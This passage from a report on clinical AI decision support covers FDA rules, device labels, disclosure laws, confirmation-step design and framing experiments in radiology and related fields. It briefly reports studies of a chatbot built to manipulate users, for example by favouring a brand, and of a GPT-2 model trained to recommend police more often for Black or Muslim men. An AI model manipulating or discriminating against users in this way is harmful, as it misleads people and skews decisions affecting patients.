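The FDA also does not routinely check whether review is possible. A developer who concludes that its product meets the criteria can sell it without asking the agency. The guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need to do "in some cases". If the FDA considers the product a device, it can object after the product is on the market. The Act also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring a function back under regulation, after notice and comment, if the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

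In the mammogram example, the developer could make the algorithm exempt by documenting the missing details about inputs, data and variables, without changing any of its recommendations. Patients would be better off only if clinicians used the extra information to catch errors.

The FDA's approach has some advantages. If legal status depended on what clinicians did, the same software could be exempt in a careful hospital and regulated in a hurried one, and the developer couldn't know which before selling it. Disclosure also helps people other than the clinician using the software, such as the hospital committee that decides whether to buy it. These are reasons to make developers disclose the basis of their software's recommendations, but they give much weaker support to removing premarket review on the assumption that clinicians will use the disclosures.

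### What the labels of cleared devices leave to the clinician

Products that do need FDA authorisation have an intended-use statement that the agency has reviewed. These statements differ mainly in how much of the diagnosis they leave to the clinician.

ContaCT is a triage tool from Viz.ai that the FDA authorised in 2018. It checks CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist by phone if it finds one. Under its label, the notified clinician is responsible for viewing the uncompressed images on a diagnostic viewer, evaluating the patient and talking to the treating physician before making decisions about care. Nobody may rely on the software to make or confirm a diagnosis. The ordinary reading of the scan continues in parallel, so if the software misses a blockage, the patient should be no worse off than if it had not been used. This protection depends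 on radiologists reading unflagged scans as carefully as before.

The ImageChecker M1000, a detection aid that the FDA approved in 1998, marks suspicious areas on screening mammograms. Under its label, the radiologist is to look at the marks only after completing her initial reading. If she follows the label, she forms her own judgment before the software can influence it.

With QuantX, a diagnostic aid for breast MRI authorised by the FDA in 2017, the radiologist selects the area for the software to analyse. The software then computes a score and compares the area with abnormalities whose diagnosis is known. The FDA's classification rule for this type of software leaves the diagnosis and the management of the patient to the clinical user. Because the radiologist has to find the abnormality first, QuantX cannot distract her with false marks elsewhere in the breast, but it can mislead her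 about whether the abnormality is cancer.

LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, is labelled differently. It screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. When the FDA authorised it in 2018, it described the software as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or result. Staff at a primary care office take the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye care professional or another screening in 12 months.

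The FDA relied on a trial at 10 primary care sites, with 819 people whose results could be fully analysed. The software detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. Of the 238 positive results, 65 (27%) were false, as were 25 (4.3%) of the 581 negative results. An eye specialist can correct a false positive at the referral visit. Under the label, the 25 people with a false negative would wait a year for their next screening, unless they sought care earlier because of symptoms.

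When no clinician reviews the result, the label has to control risk by limiting which patients are tested. LumineticsCore is for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA warned against using it for people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, for those who had had certain eye treatments, and during pregnancy, when the disease can progress rapidly. An eye specialist reading the photographs might notice such problems in any patient, but the software detects only what it was built to detect. Selecting patients still requires human judgment, because staff in the primary care office have to apply these exclusions.

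### Autonomous chest X-ray reading in Europe

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. The software issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest for a radiologist.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Thoracic radiologists, whose readings served as the reference standard, classified 1,100 X-rays as abnormal and 429 as normal. The software would have reported 130 as normal, of which 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. It therefore identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72% for the original radiology reports.

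The comparison somewhat favours the software, because it could pass doubtful cases to a radiologist, while the radiologists had to report on every case. The false omission rate was also 7.7% (10 of 130), much higher than the 99.1% suggests, since most of the patients in this group of hospitals had abnormal X-rays. ChestLink achieves its safety by reporting only the few X-rays it rates as very likely normal, which limits how much work it can take over. Here it would have saved radiologists only about 8% of the reading.

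Certification allows a company to sell such a product, but other laws may prevent a hospital from using it without a clinician. In the United Kingdom, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to have a procedure for evaluating each medical exposure and recording the result. The regulations assign such tasks to trained people, so a report by software alone would probably not comply.

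### The FDA's August 2026 scale

American labels classify products by type, such as triage or detection. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers a more general scale for generative AI that has activity and consequence as its two axes.

The paper's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show how the two axes interact. A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive information. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain or how to adjust a basal insulin dose ranks high, although the software still only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke.

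The device regulation specialist Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to standard risk management for devices, which evaluates the probability and severity of harm. As a function moves towards autonomy, she writes, oversight decreases and the probability of harm from wrong outputs rises. This is plausible if the supervising clinician catches errors. If the clinician approves nearly everything, supervised action is about as risky as autonomous action, and the developer would get credit on the scale for a safeguard that isn't working.

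According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an analysis by a health law firm, the FDA regards directiveness as a continuum. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without words such as "recommend" or "should". The agency also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an action-directing output less directive. For example, if an app tells a patient that her chest pain is probably muscular and she can safely wait until Monday, a disclaimer after that advice would have little effect.

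Lawyers and consultants differ on how firmly the FDA holds this view. Innolitics presents it as settled, while Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes it as a question the agency is still considering. Hall Render's "may not" is probably the safest reading, because the paper was written to invite comments.

This approach is in tension with the January guidance. "Talk to your doctor" and "reviewed, revised, and finalized" both assign the decision to a clinician, yet the FDA discounts the first and gives weight to the second. It has good reason to treat them differently, because a professional using decision support already has the output and the patient's data in front of her, while a patient using a chatbot has to arrange an appointment and may not recognise that anything is wrong. But neither phrase guarantees that a clinician will examine the output.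 If the FDA applied the paper's test of substance to professional software, it would have to ask whether a ranked list with one obvious favourite already directs the doctor's choice.

Hall Render reports that the FDA singles out measurement, signal-processing and laboratory test functions as ones whose outputs users may be unable to check independently. A doctor can examine a patient to check a diagnosis, but she can't tell whether a reported potassium level is right by looking at the blood sample.

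Software that starts a conversation by explaining a symptom can end it by telling the patient what to do. The FDA is considering risk over realistic conversations as a whole. When software decides whether a patient needs more urgent care, the FDA would also count both missed and unnecessary escalations as errors. An app that sent everyone with a headache to the emergency department would miss very few brain bleeds, but it would cause unnecessary scans, anxiety and crowded waiting rooms.

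Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device risk classes. The FDA states that the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal policy guidance.

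Meanwhile, the FDA is deciding individual cases, including UpDoc, which it cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a narrow, clinician-supervised product that uses a large language model. This appears to conflict with the Congressional Research Service's finding that the agency had authorised no generative device by June 2026. The product's design may explain the discrepancy. Innolitics says UpDoc has a conversational interface but follows a deterministic protocol internally, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as generative.

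### What clinicians learn about data, limits and errors

Stating that clinicians make the final decision is of little use if they don't know when the software tends to be wrong. FDA classification rules require the labelling of many authorised radiology products to cover the intended patients and users, known limitations and performance test results. For detection and diagnostic aids, the labelling must also describe the intended reading protocol, such as whether the radiologist reads the image before or together with the AI output. This information is usually in a manual or public summary, which a radiologist may never open during a shift.

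Exempt decision support has no such FDA-reviewed labelling, but another federal rule partly filled the gap for software built into electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for these record systems. Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required developers of certified systems to provide "source attributes" for the decision support they supply. For predictive tools there were 31, including the intended patients, the input variables, the uses the developer cautioned against, and measures of validity and fairness. People called the resulting document a model card or compared it to a nutrition label.

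One attribute was the tool's intended role in the decision, such as whether it was meant to inform, augment or replace clinical management. A hospital could compare this role with how its staff used the tool. Developers also had to manage risks such as unreliability and bias in their predictive tools, and to review this work every year.

The rule had limits as a guide for clinicians because it required the record system to make the attributes available to a limited set of identified users, not to every doctor who received a prediction. In practice, the main readers would be the hospital's informatics staff, who could compare the developer's test population with their own patients before switching a tool on.

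ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the source attributes and the risk management requirements for predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and some provisions follow on 1 January 2027. The transparency requirements will have lasted about two years.

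The government argues that certification rules cost too much. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the government expects the rule as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion. ONC removed only 14 certification criteria after proposing to remove 34, but it still went ahead with the cuts to decision support.

The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements in their current form, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Without them, hospitals can still ask vendors for the same information, but each will have to negotiate for it, and a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a national chain.

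Developers may still have to disclose some of this information. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises makers of predictive tools to check their customer contracts, any FDA requirements that apply to them, and nondiscrimination laws. California's documentation requirement, SB 503, starts in January 2027, just as the federal requirements end. Vendors could easily give the documents they prepare for California to hospitals elsewhere, but those hospitals would have to ask for them.

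### Notices to patients in California and Texas

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must say that AI generated it and give clear instructions for reaching a human. This disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters are exempt.

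Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the message. Suppose the woman with the head injury goes home, and software drafts a message saying that her CT scan showed no bleeding. The hospital must include the disclaimer and the contact instructions if it sends the message automatically, but it can leave both out if a nurse reads and reviews the draft first.

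AB 3030 is stricter on this point than the FDA's exemption for decision support, because it requires someone to review the message, whereas the FDA requires only that the software enable review. However, AB 3030 does not specify what the reviewer must check. The nurse can tell from the draft alone that it is polite and readable, but she would have to open the radiologist's report to find out whether it is true. A hospital that wants to avoid disclaimers has little reason to insist that she do so for every message.

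The exemption makes sense if the disclaimer is meant to warn patients that no human has taken responsibility for the text. A nurse who reviews and sends a message takes responsibility for it, much as a doctor does for a letter drafted by an assistant. The argument is weaker if the disclaimer is also meant to make patients more alert to mistakes. A patient may be the best person to notice that a message mentions an operation she never had, and she might read more critically if she knew that AI had written it.

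Under Texas SB 1188, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes must review the records and must still tell her patients that she uses AI. The statute does not prescribe wording for this notice. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, also requires notice when AI is used in relation to a health care service or treatment. The provider must inform the patient no later than the date of the first service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

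A flag that only moves a head CT up the worklist may not count as diagnostic use, but it fits quite naturally within the second Texas law's wider wording, which covers the use of AI in relation to a health care service. The hospital would then have to inform the patient once the emergency allowed it. A general sentence in the admission papers may well be enough. If so, every patient would receive the same notice, whether a radiologist had studied the scan closely or signed an AI draft after a glance.

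## Confirmation steps on the screen and the order of review

A law or label can make a radiologist responsible for reviewing an AI output, but what she must do during a shift depends on her reporting software. The software may include a forced confirmation, an interface step she must complete before continuing. Some of these steps need only a click. Others, known as cognitive forcing, are designed to make her reason before she accepts the output, for example by having her record a judgment before she sees the AI's. The best-known experiments involved drug alerts and members of the public, so their results are only a rough guide to radiology.

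### Blocking the order

A hard stop is the strictest kind of forced confirmation. A doctor enters an order, a warning appears, and the order cannot go through until she changes it or obtains an exception. The record contains the original order, the warning and whatever she ordered afterwards. Hard stops are a response to clinicians ignoring many ordinary warnings, especially those they consider clinically unimportant. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, notes this problem. But a hard stop can also delay treatment that a patient needs.

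Brian Strom's team tested an alert that almost completely blocked clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. The trial ran at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia between August 2006 and February 2007. The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to standard practice. These clinicians wrote about 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, of which 342 generated alerts, according to Penn Medicine.

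The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But four patients in the hard-stop group received a drug they needed too late. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's institutional review board ended the trial early, although Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm.

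The trial's main measure could not distinguish doctors who had avoided a dangerous drug combination from doctors who had given up on prescribing a necessary one. If a patient received an antibiotic three days late, the case would presumably still have been counted as a success at the 10-minute mark.

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), a companion trial, tested an alert milder than the hard stop. Clinicians had to answer it, whereas they could ignore the commercial alert it was compared with. Both alerts warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Requiring an answer did not reduce such prescriptions any more than the commercial alert did. The two trials involved different drugs, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that the hard stop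 worked mainly by making the order difficult to place, and less by making doctors think about it.

Hard stops are much more difficult to justify when the software is often wrong. Suppose the Danish hospital in the RAPID ICH study required a colleague's approval before a radiologist could sign "no haemorrhage" on a flagged scan. If the radiologist read every scan correctly, the requirement would delay 203 correct reports. It would not help catch the eight bleeds that the software missed, because those scans were not flagged.

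### Three ways to make people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the standard experiment on cognitive forcing with AI, recruited 199 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The researchers chose this task because clinicians are difficult and expensive to recruit.

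One group worked without AI. Two groups immediately saw suggestions from a simulated AI along with an explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The other three groups used cognitive forcing designs:

- On demand: the suggestion stayed hidden unless the participant clicked a button to see it.
- Update: the participant made a decision alone, then saw the suggestion and could change her answer.
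- Wait: the message "AI is processing the image" stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, the benefit was greater for people with a high "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how motivated someone is to think hard.

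Clinicians may be more patient with such steps than online workers. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, one researcher suggests that professionals in high-stakes fields may accept more friction, whereas people making routine decisions usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. A radiologist could belong to either group, since each head CT may be a matter of life and death but she may read dozens in a day.

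Cognitive forcing also leaves the AI's answer at the centre of the decision. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that the explanations in these designs still justify only the machine's own decision, so they only partly help clinicians find or rule out alternatives. A radiologist who waits 30 seconds for the AI's answer of "subdural haematoma" has time to consider calcification, but nothing on the screen prompts her to.

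### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

In the "update" design, a head CT opens with the AI's result hidden. The radiologist chooses "bleed", "no bleed" or "uncertain", and the software saves her answer with the time before revealing the AI's result. If the two differ, she looks again and enters a final answer. The log then contains her first judgment, the AI's output and her final judgment. Once the hospital knows whether there was a bleed, it can tell whether the AI's result corrected or misled her.

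Under the ImageChecker label, radiologists are supposed to read the mammogram before looking at the software's marks, but software can enforce this order by hiding the marks until the radiologist has entered a finding. The order is harder to enforce with triage software, because if a flag has moved a scan to the top of the worklist, the radiologist may guess the AI's answer before opening the images.

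Judging a scan before seeing the AI's answer protects the radiologist from being swayed by a wrong one, but it may also make her reluctant to change her mind. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI triage recommendations more when these matched their own expert judgment. A radiologist who has just recorded "no bleed" might therefore dismiss a correct flag that she would have investigated if she had seen it before making her own judgment.

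Some evidence also favours showing suggestions early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions from diagnostic decision support significantly improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested early suggestions in a randomised simulation where the AI offered ideas while physicians were still gathering information. The study supports the view that the benefit of diagnostic AI depends partly on how it fits into the physician's reasoning, but it also found a sign of overreliance.

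These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. Buçinca and colleagues tried to stop people from following wrong suggestions, while the research on early suggestions measured overall accuracy, which includes cases where the AI suggests something the doctor would have missed. The better order depends on which goal matters more. A family doctor facing unusual symptoms may gain a lot from an early list of possible diagnoses. A radiologist answering a yes-or-no question about a scan has less need for ideas, and if nearly four in five flags are false, she has good reason to look at the scan herself first.

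Forced judgment can also become a formality. A radiologist in a hurry could enter "uncertain" for every scan to see the AI's answer sooner. If the software did not allow "uncertain", she could enter "no bleed", which would be right for most scans.

A delay is easier to build, but it leaves much weaker evidence that the radiologist read the scan first. When she opens the scan, a timer runs before the AI's result appears, which is meant to stop her from going straight to that result. The log records only that the time passed. She may spend it reading the scan, in which case she loses almost no time, or answering a message. For a patient who might need urgent surgery, the harm of delaying the alert itself would outweigh the benefit. Hospitals should also avoid copying the experiment's processing message, since no AI was processing anything. Clinicians who discovered that the message was false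 might reasonably wonder what else on the screen was false.

### Mixed results since 2021

In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that nobody had explored how forcing strategies might affect decisions in psychiatric care. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) have since studied this for decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report that three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

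This agrees with what Buçinca and colleagues found about need for cognition, and it counts against mandatory confirmation. A clinician who enjoys working through difficult cases would probably examine the output even if the rule didn't require it. The rule is mainly for clinicians who wouldn't, and they seem to benefit least from the forcing step.

O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019) also tested cognitive forcing without AI in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a randomised trial in which medical professionals from the United Kingdom, Ireland and North America solved written cases designed to provoke biased reasoning. The tool did not reduce their diagnostic errors, although doctors in separate interviews responded well to it. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles that people give to language models in decisions, cites work in which cognitive forcing may have made automation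 bias worse.

The results may be mixed because a forcing step can give people time and a reason to think, but not information they lack. Someone looking at a photograph of a meal can usually see ingredients such as rice, but someone judging whether a patient will become violent has much less to check the AI's answer against. If so, forcing should work better for image reading than for risk scores, but testing this would need a trial with radiologists.

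### Making disagreement more expensive

The most basic confirmation step is a single accept button. The AI's result appears beside the scan, the radiologist clicks "accept", and the report opens. The system logs her name, the output and the time. The button prevents an output from going unseen, but it encourages radiologists to click by reflex, and those clicks later look like approval.

A confirmation click also does little to stop clinicians from following a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists, who were looking at the images themselves, rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

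Another common design offers "accept" and "reject", and asks for a reason after a rejection. Accepting takes one click, but a radiologist who rejects a flag must then select a reason, such as "calcification", or type an explanation in a second window. The reasons help the hospital and the manufacturer find recurring faults, and having to give one discourages careless overrides. However, the extra steps also give a tired radiologist an incentive to let a doubtful flag stand.

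Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, report a large effect of this kind. Their system presents AI estimates of the severity of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, which a psychologist can confirm, raise, lower or defer. Adding one confirmation click to overrides raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points. Confirming an estimate took one click in both versions.

The result also comes entirely from a simulation, in which no psychologists took part. The researchers used data from 276 recorded interviews to generate 480,000 simulated decisions. For each case, a program assigned probabilities to confirming, raising and lowering the AI's estimate, then picked one of these actions at random according to those probabilities. To represent the extra click, the program changed an override it had picked to a confirmation if the override's probability was below a threshold.

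In a made-up example, the simulated psychologist has a 55% chance of confirming the estimate, a 35% chance of lowering it and a 10% chance of raising it. With a threshold of 15%, every decision to raise the estimate becomes a confirmation, so acceptance rises from 55% to 65%. Under this rule, the extra click can only increase acceptance. The size of the increase depends on the probabilities and threshold the researchers chose, so the 22.9-point increase is largely a result of how they set up the model.

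The program's decision rule uses the AI's estimates but not the patient's true condition, so the simulated psychologists cannot recognise a wrong output. Cenacchi and colleagues present the higher acceptance as a gain in reliability, but accepting more outputs is an improvement only if the additional ones are correct. The simulation plausibly assumes that people tend to take the easier path, but it is not evidence of what a psychologist would do. It may still be useful for its stated purpose of testing software before recruiting clinicians.

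Requiring people to write something had little success in at least one experiment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave 150 participants two tasks with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by favouring a brand. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without any intervention, and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. Each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from the written response.

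A hospital that wants radiologists to give reasons, without favouring agreement with the AI, could make accepting and rejecting a flag take equal effort. It could require the radiologist to find something on the image either way, by asking her to mark the bleed if she accepts the flag or the calcification that resembles one if she rejects it.

### Second readers and pre-filled drafts

A hospital can also bring in another person when the clinician and the AI disagree. The radiologist enters her finding, and the software compares it with the AI's. If they match, she can sign. If they differ, a colleague reads the scan and decides, preferably without knowing which answer came from the software. The log records both people's findings and the AI's. Many European breast screening programmes already have two people read each mammogram and resolve their disagreements, whereas here a second person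 reads the scan only if the first disagrees with the software.

This design guards against a single reader wrongly overruling the AI or giving in to it under pressure, but nobody checks the cases where the two agree. If the radiologist sees an incorrect AI flag first and it persuades her, the error goes uncaught. Agreeing is also quicker, because a disagreement means waiting for a colleague. The design therefore works best if the radiologist records her finding before seeing the AI's.

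The workload could be considerable. On the 844 Danish scans, a radiologist who was always right would disagree with the software 211 times, on 203 false flags and eight missed bleeds, so a colleague would have to read a quarter of all the scans. Software as accurate as the Florida tool would produce far fewer disagreements.

The radiologist edits the AI's pre-filled draft and signs it, and the log stores both versions. The draft saves typing, and the signature keeps unapproved text out of the patient's record. However, she can easily overlook a finding that the draft omits, because the page contains no wrong sentence to correct.

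The hospital could add a forcing step. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. In one version they had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, in another they had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and in a third they had to do both.

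The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Combining it with the "what if" questions may have been useless or even harmful. Participants nevertheless considered the "what if" questions more helpful. This finding and the poor ratings in the food experiment suggest that hospitals shouldn't choose a confirmation step by asking clinicians which one they like.

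In radiology, a confirmation step might require the radiologist to identify, before the draft report opens, which parts of the scan the software was not built to assess. This would direct attention to omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent draft. After many scans, however, radiologists might answer without thinking.

### Twenty seconds per study

If a confirmation step takes 20 seconds, a radiologist who reads 100 studies a day spends about 33 minutes on confirmation, or roughly 7% of an eight-hour shift. The table applies the same 20 seconds to the Danish scans and shows how the total time depends on which results the hospital chooses to confirm.

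| Scans that need confirmation | Number | Total time | AI errors among them | Time per AI error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 844 | 281 minutes | 211 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Flagged scans only | 258 | 86 minutes | 203 | 25 seconds |
| Unflagged scans only | 586 | 195 minutes | 8 | 24 minutes |

The last column is far too optimistic because it assumes that the radiologist catches every error with the step and none without it. She reads every scan anyway and would correct many errors regardless. If the step is the reason she catches one error in 10, each additional catch takes 10 times as long as the table shows.

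Confirming only the flagged scans can catch false alarms but not missed bleeds, which are usually more dangerous. To find one missed bleed, a radiologist would have to confirm about 73 unflagged scans, nearly all of them correctly classified. Spending 24 minutes to find a bleed may be reasonable, but it is difficult to stay attentive through the 72 scans where confirmation makes no difference.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing too many of them, especially unimportant ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance can slow this down. They also cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task. A confirmation box that appears while a radiologist is scrolling through a scan is therefore badly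 timed. Showing it after she has finished looking and before she signs would be better.

Cenacchi and colleagues, summarising earlier work, add that hard stops often lead to unsafe workarounds. A doctor who knows that one diagnosis triggers a block may enter a different one to get past it, which makes the safeguard ineffective and leaves a false entry in the patient's record.

Confirmation will take less time if clinicians stop thinking about it. A reflex click takes perhaps two seconds, or a little over three minutes for 100 studies. A hospital that finds its confirmation step takes almost no time should not assume the step is working, because its radiologists may have learned to click through it.

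### What an audit log can show

An audit log is a software record of what users did and when. The SimClinician log stores the case, the AI's estimates, the chosen action, the final estimates and the time. A radiology system could also record when the scan opened, which images appeared on the screen and for how long.

Such a log can show that no review took place. If a radiologist accepted a flag at 14:02 and first opened the scan at 14:05, she accepted it without seeing the images, unless she had seen them on another system. The log can also show that the software displayed the AI's result before she recorded her own, which matters if the hospital claims that its radiologists judge independently.

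Proving that a review did take place is much harder. An image may be open while the radiologist studies it or while she is on the phone, and an unedited draft may be unread. In SimClinician, simulated psychologists left the same kind of log as real ones would, with hundreds of thousands of confirmations and overrides, although no person had reviewed any of the cases. Most decisions took less than 150 milliseconds, which would have revealed the simulation, but a programmer could easily have added a pause.

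Patterns across many cases are more informative than single entries. A radiologist who accepts 99% of outputs may be clicking without looking, or the software may be very good. The hospital can tell which only by checking what she did when the software was wrong, so someone has to establish the correct answers. It would also need enough wrong outputs to compare, and for missed bleeds this could take thousands of scans per radiologist.

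Researchers can also compare what clinicians write. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether physicians with a chatbot's help wrote noticeably different clinical notes from those without it. A classification program could barely distinguish the two groups' notes, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The paper treats this as strong evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. The comparison is better evidence than a log of clicks, but it describes groups of physicians and can't show whether a particular physician reviewed the output for a particular patient. Copying may also leave little trace if the chatbot tends to write what a physician would have written anyway.

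A judgment recorded before the AI's output appears is the best evidence that a radiologist first read a particular scan herself, unless she entered a placeholder. A single "no bleed" could be either a careful reading or a placeholder. But if she entered "no bleed" for 300 consecutive emergency scans and then changed her answer whenever the AI flagged one, the hospital would have good reason to doubt that she had read them first.

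## How the wording and presentation of a suggestion affect the decision

The wording of the software's output can sway a radiologist even if they complete every confirmation step. Suggestion framing is the wording and presentation that make an output read as information, an option or an instruction. Framing has changed clinicians' decisions in experiments, but the results conflict on which framing is safest.

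### One finding, four wordings

Suppose the software detects a thin bleed on the head CT of the 70-year-old woman who fell. Its developer could present the result in at least four ways:

- a bare finding: "Possible blood beneath the skull, left side, 5 mm";
- a risk score: "Probability of haemorrhage: 78%";
- a list of options: "Repeat the scan in six hours, pause blood thinners, or refer to neurosurgery";
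- an instruction: "Refer to neurosurgery now".

The bare finding is the easiest of these outputs to check, because the radiologist can look at a particular place on the scan and decide whether the bright area is blood. With the risk score, she has to compare a number with a threshold for acting, which she usually has to supply herself, so two doctors who both believe the 78% may still treat the patient differently.

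The list offers three actions, all of which assume that the bleed is real, so a doctor comparing them may forget to ask whether the bright area is only a calcification. The instruction leaves her to comply or refuse, and it contains several judgments she can't see, such as that a 5 mm bleed in this patient needs a surgeon's opinion. The FDA takes some account of these differences when it decides which decision support to regulate.

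*Owning Decisions*, a philosophy paper on AI decision support, argues that purely descriptive systems, which report findings without recommending action, can still favour certain goals and values. A developer who sets a low threshold for flagging blood has already decided that a missed bleed is worse than a false alarm.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians think aloud while treating simulated sepsis patients with eight kinds of AI information, including unusual features of the case, other doctors' actions and recommended plans. Different kinds affected their reasoning in different ways, such as helping them resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. Most confirmation screens use AI more narrowly, to offer an answer for the doctor to accept or reject.

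### Police or medical help: the crisis hotline experiment

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment that compared an instruction with a descriptive flag. The participants were 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and for each one chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the man was Caucasian or African-American, and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim.

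One group decided without AI. The other four saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. Using only 2,000 short example sentences, the researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. An unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often, whatever the man's race or religion. Participants saw the advice as either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, the instruction groups saw a recommendation to send it, while the flag groups saw no flag.

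Without AI, neither clinicians nor lay people were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. With biased AI instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The figures for lay people were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience offered little protection. With biased flags, neither group showed a significant disparity.

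Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a suggestion to call the police raised participants' odds of doing so. An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

| | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Lay people | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

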